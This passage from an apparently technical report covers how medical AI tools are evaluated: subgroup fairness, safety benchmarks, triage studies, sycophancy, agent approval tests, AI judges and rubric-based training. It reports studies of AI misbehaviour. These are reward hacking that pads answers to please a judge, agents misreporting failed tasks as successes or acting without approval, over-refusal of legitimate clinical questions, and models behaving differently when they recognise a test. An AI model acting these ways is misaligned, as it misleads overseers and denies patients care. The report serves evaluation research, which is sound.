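Neither method removes the need to correct for multiple comparisons. With 400 comparisons at the 5% level, about 20 would be significant even if no group differed. The standard correction splits the 5% equally among the comparisons, so each one needs about 2.8 times as many patients to keep the same chance of detecting a real gap. A milder correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, so it misses fewer real gaps but allows some false ones. With very few cases, correction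 can make a significant finding impossible. In one part of the pain audit, Young and Matthews had only six cases, so the smallest p-value their test could produce was about 0.03. With seven comparisons, the correction required a p-value below about 0.007.

### Fairness drift

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance that changes differently in different groups over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They used data from 2013 to train models, each made of many decision trees, to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then followed two versions of each model through 2023, one left unchanged and one updated whenever its overall calibration declined.

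The updates had mixed effects on fairness. In the readmission model, the gap in accuracy between women and men had widened, and updating brought it back to near its original size. In the pneumonia model, accuracy had fallen further for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved accuracy for both but did not close the gap.

Updating also improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women, which left a wider gap between them than in the original model. The original model's gap had narrowed only because its calibration got worse for men and stayed the same for women. Choosing a model by the gap alone would therefore have favored the one that had become worse for men. One likely reason updating helped men more is that about nine in ten operations were on men, so their data largely determined the overall calibration that guided the updates.

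Davis and colleagues describe the work as exploratory. Their updates adjusted the predicted risks without retraining the models, so the study can't show how much full retraining would change the gaps. Even this dataset had too few patients from some groups. It included 11,396 operations on Native American patients from 2014 on, or about 290 per quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, that is about three deaths per quarter, which is far too few to measure sensitivity.

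### Whether fairness transfers to another hospital

A model that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another. One suspected cause is that models infer a patient's group from the image and use it as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues could identify female patients from CheXzero's internal data with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists identified patients' race barely better than chance. If older patients at one hospital more often have fluid around the lungs, a model could treat signs of age as evidence of fluid. At a hospital where age and fluid are less closely linked, this shortcut would cause more missed cases in young patients and more false alarms in old ones. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined such shortcuts in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology,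 using both the original data sources and outside ones.

In the X-ray audit, which model was fairer depended on the hospital. The audit compared CheXzero with an older kind of model that was trained on labeled diagnoses and had similar overall accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on held-out images from the Boston hospital whose data had trained it, but the other model generally had smaller gaps on the four outside datasets. A buyer comparing fairness on the Boston results alone would have chosen CheXzero, even though it was generally less fair on the outside data.

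### A release test for an updated model

The subgroup element in the FDA's 2026 proposal leaves the pass mark to the manufacturer. For an updated model, the evidence above supports these checks:

- Run the old and new versions on the same recent patients, and test for a loss of sensitivity in each high-priority group. Include the original version to catch bio-creep.
- Check false alarms and calibration in each group, since sensitivity can rise simply because the new version marks more people.
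- Repeat the comparison at several hospitals, including some that supplied no training data.
- For a language model, swap identities in the exact configuration that patients will use. Use several names per group, repeat the runs and count the direction of the changes.
- List the groups that are too small to test, and do not count them as having passed.

The developer also needs a rule for what counts as fair. The rule could set a maximum performance gap between groups or a minimum performance level that every group must reach. The table applies both rules to three invented updates, along with a limit on how much any group's performance may fall.

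| | Sensitivity in women | Sensitivity in men | Gap of at most 5 points | At least 85% in each group | No group loses more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 88% | 90% | | | |
| Update A | 89% | 96% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Update B | 83% | 84% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Update C | 86% | 97% | Fail | Pass | Fail |

A maximum gap makes inequality visible even when every group does reasonably well. If a system catches 97% of sick men and 86% of sick women, women have good reason to object. But the rule blocks update A, which helps everyone, and allows update B, which harms everyone. A minimum level allows A, blocks B, and needs only half as many patients per group to measure. However, it also allows update C, in which women lose 2 points while men gain 7.

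A minimum level and a limit on losses together give the right decision on all three updates, so those two rules should decide whether a version can be released. A large gap between groups is better treated as a reason to investigate. After releasing update A, the developer should find out why men gained 6 points and women only 1, and collect more data from women before the next update.

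## Tests of safety behavior and alignment

Two assistants can get nearly the same score on a medical test but give unsafe answers at very different rates. On *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 66.8%. Yet 27.0% of Claude's answers contained unsafe advice or left out something necessary for safety, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's.

An accuracy score gives the same weight to confusing two harmless rashes as to missing a heart attack. It can also overlook omissions. An answer about a sudden, severe headache can be entirely true and never mention the emergency department. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models had higher average harm scores for omissions than for harmful advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful advice.

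Too much caution also does harm. A needless referral can lead to unnecessary tests and treatment, and it takes an appointment from someone sicker. A safety test therefore has to count errors of both too much and too little caution, and weight each by the harm it could cause.

### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria. *Medmarks* (2026) adds that a language model generated most of the conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

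score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a conversation about chest pain has four criteria: telling the patient to call an ambulance (10 points), asking when the pain began (5), explaining possible causes (5) and saying that care can wait until tomorrow (−8). An answer that asks, explains and advises waiting scores (5 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 10%. With more criteria, a dangerous answer can outscore a safe one. If the positive points total 60, an answer that earns 50 and loses 8 for advising the patient to wait scores 70%, while a safe answer that earns 40 scores 67%.

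HealthBench also measures worst-at-k, the expected lowest score among k answers drawn at random from several answers to the same conversation. If three answers score 80%, 70% and 30%, the average is 60%, the expected worst of two is 43% and the worst of three is 30%.

OpenAI's o3 led the first results with an average of 60%, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was a third lower. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the same worst-case measure to a different set of 60 cases. With ten answers per case, scores fell by two-thirds for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B, and by about one-third for MedGPT, a specialized medical model. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

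A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations that doctors wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians. About a third were deliberate attempts to make it fail, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so the official score adjusts for length. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside the product ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. This comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI built both the test and the product, and doctors rarely write chat-style answers. The 11-point gap between the model by itself and the same model inside the product is a better reason to test the finished product.

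A high score does not rule out dangerous errors, because a criterion catches only what its writer expected. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting one medical error into each of many answers by o3 and grading both versions. The errors included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their judgments the error would change diagnosis or management. Yet the score most often stayed the same. On HealthBench, the share of pairs in which the original scored higher was only about 20 percentage points larger than the share in which the altered answer scored higher. On HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per conversation compared with HealthBench's 11, the scores barely distinguished original answers from altered ones.

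Wrong doses were among the errors the criteria caught least often, so the developer of a device that gives dosing advice needs separate dose checks with exact expected values.

### Severity and omission in NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded the actions an answer recommends instead of its general quality. They based 100 cases in ten specialties on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altering details to protect patients' privacy. Each case has ten variants whose changed details should not affect the advice.

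For each case, the researchers listed plausible good and bad actions, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that carrying it out could. Ratings of 4 to 6 count as neither. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Precision is the weighted share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that the answer recommends. The main score combines them:

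F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has four appropriate actions with a total weight of 34. Omitting the first would cause severe harm, omitting the second moderate harm, and omitting either of the others mild harm. An answer that omits only the first includes three of the four actions, but its recall is 10/34, or 29%. If it also recommends a moderately harmful drug, its precision is 10/18, or 56%, and its F1 is 38%.

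Wu and colleagues later extended the results to 2026 models. They found that 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Every system did better than doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, but a doctor without AI would rarely do nothing.

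These percentages assume that someone follows the advice exactly and does nothing else. The grader also often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they gave stable rankings, not because clinicians had judged one severe error to be as bad as 24 mild ones. A hospital should therefore check the rate of severe errors separately, since a system can have a good F1 and still make a few very dangerous omissions.

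### Escalating emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for consumers, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its triage, meaning its advice on how soon a patient needs care, and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. They presented each of 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, and compared the 960 answers with urgency levels set by three physicians. The assistant recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the assistant sent none of the non-urgent patients to the emergency room but often told them to see a doctor when they only needed rest.

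Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of ChatGPT making a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high when the case description played down the symptoms. That would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo that suicide alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than in those where someone described how they would hurt themselves.

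OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect typical use. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access at the time.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, an independent critique, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the 52% to four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Each case appeared under 16 conditions, and 28 of the 33 failures were on the asthma cases. The researchers then gave one version of each case to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the format.

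| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Choice of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

When the models answered the rewritten cases in free text, the AI judges classified every failure as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test gave a bad result or couldn't be done.

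The criticism greatly weakens the 52% as an estimate of how often such assistants fail. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product. In the original data, the product also underestimated the urgency of the asthma case without measurements in 15 of 16 answers, although a clinician who reviewed the case for the critics did not think it clearly required the emergency department. The effect of playing down symptoms has some independent support, since Claude Opus 4.6's answers to the original emergency cases also varied most when symptoms were played down.

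OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than older models and physicians did. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians, tended toward caution in triage. Such caution is less of a problem in an assistant for clinicians than in one for the public, because a clinician can overrule a needless referral.

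### Staying within intended use

A device can fail to fulfill its intended use by refusing legitimate requests, as well as exceed it by doing too much. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals by 20 models on 610 HealthBench conversations related to mental health. Eighteen models refused none. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and clinicians' requests about patient care, and Claude Fable 5 refused three about diseases such as Alzheimer's. The refusals lowered Claude Opus 5's average score only from 63.1% to 62.0%, so the average alone would not reveal them.

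Those ten refusals would be failures in a device that advises psychiatrists on medication, but correct in one that only books appointments. A general benchmark can't distinguish the two cases, so the developer has to write one set of requests that the device should fulfill and another that it should decline. The developer also has to report the results for each set separately, because a device that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the second.

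Some requests belong in neither set. For example, an insulin assistant should refuse a patient's request to exceed the clinician's dose limit, but it should urge emergency care if the patient mentions crushing chest pain, even though chest pain is outside its intended use.

### Admitting uncertainty

An assistant that is uncertain because the patient has left something out should usually ask about it, but if medicine has no settled answer, it should explain what is unknown.

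In the free-text part of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' experiment, 60% of 720 answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report, such as a glucose reading. Only 37% asked the patient a direct question, from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. These counts are approximate because they come from a keyword search. The original triage test had told the assistant to choose a triage level even if it would normally ask a question first, so it penalized answers that a clinician might consider sensible.

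A fairer test would fix the patient's replies in advance and grade the advice after the assistant has had a chance to ask questions. It could also include patients who can't answer, because an assistant that keeps asking questions while a patient is having a heart attack is unsafe.

Setting the pass mark also requires care because physicians disagree about whether answers meet the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found disagreement in 22.5% of cases overall, 30.0% for criteria on seeking context and 25.8% for emergency referrals. Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers can therefore reduce disagreement by specifying what the patient knows and what the assistant could find out by asking.

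### Resisting a false premise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested it with requests based on a false premise, such as explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug. The models could recognize the false premise, since earlier tests had shown that they could match brand and generic names almost perfectly.

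GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B did best but rejected only 21. Telling GPT-4o that it could refuse raised its rejections from 0 to 31. When the prompt also told the models to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each rejected 47 requests and gave the correct reason. Llama 3 8B also rejected many more requests than it had under the original instructions, but mostly without giving the correct reason.

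Training worked even without such hints. After fine-tuning on 300 false requests with suitable refusals, GPT-4o mini rejected all 100 false requests about cancer drugs it had not seen in training, up from 12. But the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini fulfilled only 15 of 20 valid requests, and the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals. Patients with reasonable questions would still not get an answer, and 20 requests are too few to measure how often that would happen.

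These models all predate 2025, but newer ones can still give way when a user keeps pushing. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) uses 600 written conversations in which a patient states an unsafe belief and then argues for it in four further messages, citing personal experience, friends and online articles before demanding agreement. Across 20 models, most of them small or from 2025 or earlier, unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% of first answers to 75.7% of fifth answers. Averaged over all five answers, the rate was 21.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, the lowest in the test, and 66.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither is its maker's strongest model, so the results do not show how the leading models behave.

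An instruction not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% of answers. Longer reasoning delayed unsafe agreement by an average of 1.8 messages in GPT-OSS-20B but made Phi-4-Mini agree sooner. Developers therefore have to test such remedies on the model they intend to use, over whole conversations. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) recommends separate counts for models that accept a false claim at once and models that abandon a correct answer later. This distinction is useful because better medical knowledge may help with the first failure but is less likely to help with the second, where the model has already given the right answer.

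### Tool errors and approval in agents

An agent that can place orders should be tested on its actions as well as its words. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that researchers examined error recovery and clinician oversight less consistently than task accuracy.

To test how an agent handles tool errors, an evaluator runs a task normally and then repeats it with one deliberate fault. The records system might time out, return another patient's kidney results or report success for an order it never saved. After a timeout, the agent should check whether the first order went through before trying again, or the patient may get a double dose. If the results belong to someone else, it should stop and tell the clinician. The evaluator compares the final record with the correct one. It also separately counts the runs in which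 the agent reported a failed task as a success, because staff have no reason to look for those errors.

PhysicianBench, the test based on real consultations, uses 670 checkpoints to grade its 100 tasks. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes some as automatic checks of the patient's record and others as graded criteria for reasoning and documentation. An evaluator could add deliberate faults to such tasks without designing a new grading system.

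To test whether an agent waits for approval, evaluators first list actions that staff cannot easily undo, such as giving a drug or sending a patient a diagnosis. When the agent proposes one of these actions, a simulated clinician approves it, refuses it, does not reply, or approves a lower dose. The agent fails if it acts without valid approval or gives the original dose when only a lower one was approved. Evaluators should also check the request, because a clinician who sees only "adjust insulin" can't judge whether the dose is safe. If an agent asks permission for every trivial step, busy staff may start approving requests without reading them.

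An agent that never acts without approval in 200 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 1.5%, so it is safer for the records system to block any irreversible order that lacks a clinician's signature. Evaluators can then test that block as they would ordinary software, and check whether the agent can get around it through another tool.

### Whose interests an aligned system should serve

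Suppose a patient with knee pain asks an assistant for an MRI scan. The clinician would try exercise first, the hospital earns money from scans, and the manufacturer wants patients to keep using its product. Whether recommending the scan counts as aligned depends on whose wishes come first.

The argument for giving priority to the patient's own choice is convincing when the choice depends on values, such as whether to accept a drug's side effects for a longer life. It is much less convincing when the choice rests on a false belief, which is why *MedPRESS* counts agreement with such beliefs as a failure.

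Another position is that the patient's health, as clinicians judge it, comes first. In NOHARM, for example, raters considered only medical harm to the patient and ignored costs. This approach gives evaluators a clear standard, but clinicians disagree with one another and may not know what matters most to a particular patient.

A third position defines alignment as keeping to the authorized intended use. A regulator can check this more easily than whether the system serves a patient's interest. However, the manufacturer writes the intended-use statement, and no such statement can settle every conflict that arises in a conversation.

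A hospital can also argue that its instructions should take precedence, because it is responsible for care and knows its staff, drugs and budget. Some instructions are legitimate even when they disadvantage an individual patient. For example, a hospital with one scanner has to keep it free for urgent cases. An instruction to recommend scans because they are profitable has no such justification.

The most defensible standard combines these positions in a fixed order. Protection from serious harm comes first, and the patient's informed choice then decides between medically acceptable options. The hospital and the manufacturer may limit what the system offers, but not make it mislead the patient about what would help. If a scan would be useful but the hospital does not offer it, the assistant should tell the patient that instead of claiming that the scan has no value.

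Evaluators can test this standard by running the same case with and without a hidden instruction, such as "promote our imaging center". They need to repeat the runs, as in the tests that swap a patient's identity, to separate the instruction's effect from random variation. If the instruction makes the assistant recommend more unnecessary scans, the system has failed, even if its other answers are polite and accurate.

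### Retesting alignment after an update

A newer model is not necessarily better at these tasks. In *HealthBench-Psych*, the newest release in three model families scored below its predecessor. The score fell from 62.0% with Claude Opus 5 to 59.1% with Claude Fable 5, from 62.7% with Kimi K2.6 to 56.8% with Kimi K3, and from 62.4% with GPT-5.5 to 61.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The last drop is small enough that it may not be real. A supplier's update could therefore make a mental health assistant worse even if the new model did better on general tests.

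Fine-tuning can change behavior far outside the subject of the training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), language models fine-tuned on bad medical advice also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. The models were small by current standards and the bad advice was deliberate. A developer that trains on unchecked conversations could include bad advice by accident, although probably in a much smaller proportion.

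Training against a known failure can also give false reassurance. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) found that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas transferred better, and reduced the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned models did reject false requests about singers, writers and places as well as drugs, but those requests all had the same form, with two names for one thing.

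If a developer has trained a model to reject false claims about drug names, the release test should also include false claims about scans or symptoms, and longer conversations in which the patient argues back. Even then, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues note, models can behave differently when they recognize a test, which makes the results harder to extrapolate to real patients.

The developer should also run the old and new versions on the same conversations and look for negative flips, which here are conversations where the old version kept to safe advice but the new one abandoned it.

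## Evidence on AI models used as graders

Clinicians can grade free-text answers against a rubric (a set of written criteria), but according to *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, this costs $5 to $10 per query. At that price, having one clinician grade five answers to each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would cost $125,000 to $250,000, and the grading would have to be repeated for each new version of the model. Developers therefore often use AI models as graders instead.

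Ordinary code can handle some checks, such as verifying a dose calculation, without an AI judge. A judge is useful for questions that require interpretation, such as whether a visit note records that the patient stopped a drug because of side effects.

### Checking a judge against clinicians

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a November 2026 perspective by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Rutgers and Stanford, explains how to validate an AI judge. The first step is to freeze the judge's model version, rubric, prompt, example answers and settings. If the supplier later updates the underlying model, the result is a new judge, even if the name stays the same.

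Several clinicians then apply the same rubric to the same cases without seeing the judge's scores or one another's. Blinding is important because people tend to follow a machine's suggestion. In a mammography study that the perspective cites, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

The team decides in advance how to handle disagreements among clinicians. Some criteria have a right answer, such as whether a note includes the instruction to seek emergency care, so clinicians who disagree can settle on one label. On other criteria, such as whether a note is complete enough, competent clinicians can reasonably differ, and the judge's rating only has to fall within their range. The team also sets the pass mark in advance, for instance the minimum share of unsafe notes that the judge must catch.

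Using several clinicians matters because a judge that matches one physician may not match another. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more. Many studies do much less validation. The paper reports that a review of 49 healthcare studies that used judges found no expert validation in 13, and the others used a median of three experts.

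### Ten disagreements in 100 notes

The perspective uses a hypothetical example to show that a good judge and a useless one can agree with clinicians equally often. An AI judge checks 100 notes by an AI scribe, software that drafts the record of a consultation. The judge disagrees with the clinicians on ten notes, passing five that are unsafe and flagging five that are safe.

| | 50 of the notes are unsafe | 5 of the notes are unsafe |
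|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes caught | 45 | 0 |
| Unsafe notes missed | 5 | 5 |
| Safe notes wrongly flagged | 5 | 5 |
| Safe notes passed | 45 | 90 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 90% |
| Share of unsafe notes caught | 90% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe, a judge that flagged five notes at random would agree with them 90.5% of the time on average, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance. A judge that passed every note would reach 95% agreement.

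Five unsafe notes are also too few to show that a judge is reliable. A judge that catches only 70% of unsafe notes on average would still catch all five 17% of the time. The team should add more notes with known errors and report those results separately, because errors are rarer in ordinary use.

### Facts missing from a note

AI judges are much better at spotting a false statement than an omitted fact. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of consultation notes to measure this. One note in each pair was intact. In 298 pairs, the other note left out a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered fact.

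The researchers tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model. The designs varied in whether the judge also checked for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it graded once or eight times. The researchers measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The rate was 79% to 94% when facts had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when facts had been removed.

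In practice, a judge sees one note without an intact copy to compare it with. Two designs that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the intact ones. One likely reason is that a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to check, as a false statement would.

Detection of missing facts improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt that did this caught 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones. A longer procedure with separate steps caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked a fact, the single prompt would catch 37 of them and wrongly flag 56 intact notes, while the longer procedure would catch 25 and wrongly flag 24.

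Fox and colleagues set both methods' thresholds after seeing the data, and the thresholds did not carry over to real scribes' notes. The eight original designs ran without reasoning before the answer, to match the cost limits of ordinary use. The single prompt's success depended on such reasoning, so results from judges run without it may understate what judges can do with it.

### How the instruction changes the verdict

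An AI judge can rank answers in roughly the right order but set its pass mark far too low. In a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Gershon and colleagues tested AI judges on answers from a pediatric decision-support system. The perspective *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports that the judges' ratings agreed with physicians' ratings on a graded safety scale, but that when the prompt asked only for pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. The perspective does not give the number of unsafe answers, and if there were only a few, the range would be imprecise.

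Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured the effect of the instruction directly, as part of an audit of three commercial scribes. They had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 possible errors from 115 notes twice, with the same note and transcript but different instructions. The strict instruction was to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to, and the lenient one was to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected.

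The model confirmed 121 errors (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Changing the model to GPT-5.5 had a smaller effect, raising the share of errors confirmed under the strict instruction to 17.8%. The true rate is unknown, but two clinicians, one of them an author, reviewed 13 errors that the strict review had rejected despite rating them important, and considered all 13 genuine. A scribe's published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's exact instruction, and two vendors' rates are comparable only if the same judge produced both.

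Some AI judges agree closely with clinicians. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians on answers to patients' questions about surgery, with a kappa of 0.852. These figures imply chance agreement of about 53%, so the high agreement isn't explained by nearly every answer passing. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* reports that a judge's average ratings were 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than rheumatologists' on a three-point scale, though the study covered only ten cases. A judge therefore needs to be checked against clinicians on each task.

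Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* describes a panel including GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which no judge graded a model from its own developer. This prevents judges from favoring their own developer's models but does not remove errors that all the judges share. In Gershon and colleagues' study, panels agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed more with one another than with physicians.

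### When scores decide what changes

Once a team uses an AI judge's scores to choose a prompt or train a model, the system starts to adapt to the judge, including its mistakes. For example, if a rubric has no item on follow-up instructions, an AI scribe loses no points for leaving out "return if the chest pain comes back." If its notes score well otherwise, the team may select the version that omits such warnings most often.

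Choosing between prompts is enough to cause this, without any training. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* examined replacing an expert panel with a model judge. According to the perspective, replacing the panel with one such judge changed which text was preferred in 41.7% of paired comparisons. The perspective also describes a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when one judge graded the answers, but by only 13.1 when another did. The same prompt reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

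When an AI judge is used in training, the model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to raise its score without giving better answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduced reward hacking by planting known biases in a judge, which let them identify when it began.

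### Two medical training studies

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. They used GPT-4o mini as the judge in one run and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the points the model had newly earned. The share of these points that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

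Even the stronger judge did not ensure better answers. The panel of three models favored the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but favored the untrained model on 78.4% when comparing the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were part of the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. A rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead.

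*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up points. If a correct decision to call an ambulance earns as many points as a reminder to drink water, a model can miss the first and make up the loss with easy advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which are the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training.

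| Version of the model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on the same criteria in groups, where a group counts only if every item in it is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Trained on rewritten groups that also fail for stated errors | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on added points answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required a referral that was not buried in text. Shortening the answers barely helped. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, but the best version in the table still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

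Developers can look for this weakness before training by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changes. When the researchers did this, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Training on such a reward encourages the model to pad its answers. A second judge can reveal the problem during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family grades the model every 20 steps, and a growing gap between the two judges' scores is a warning sign.

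In both studies, AI models also did the independent grading, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The trained models were small, and neither study measured harm to patients. But *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites several clinical models that improved on benchmarks after training on judge scores. Two of the reports on these models include blinded ratings by clinicians, which are stronger evidence than another judge's score. However, none of the studies isolated the effect of the judge's labels in a prospective comparison with clinicians' labels, so they can't show whether a judge can replace clinicians in training.

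### Sealed cases, independent assessors and rollback

The perspective proposes that a judge used to guide a change should not also help decide whether to release it. The new and current versions would answer a sealed set of cases that nobody used in development. Assessors who had no part in building the judge or choosing the new version would grade the answers, without knowing which version wrote them or how the judge scored them. The team would set the non-inferiority margin in advance and examine harms and patient groups separately.

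An experiment by Fox and colleagues shows why the cases need to be sealed. They used an automated search to improve a judge's prompt for checking facts. The winning prompt did 5.2 percentage points better than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points worse on 47 that the search had never used. Reusing the sealed set to guide revisions would bring back the test-set leak described earlier.

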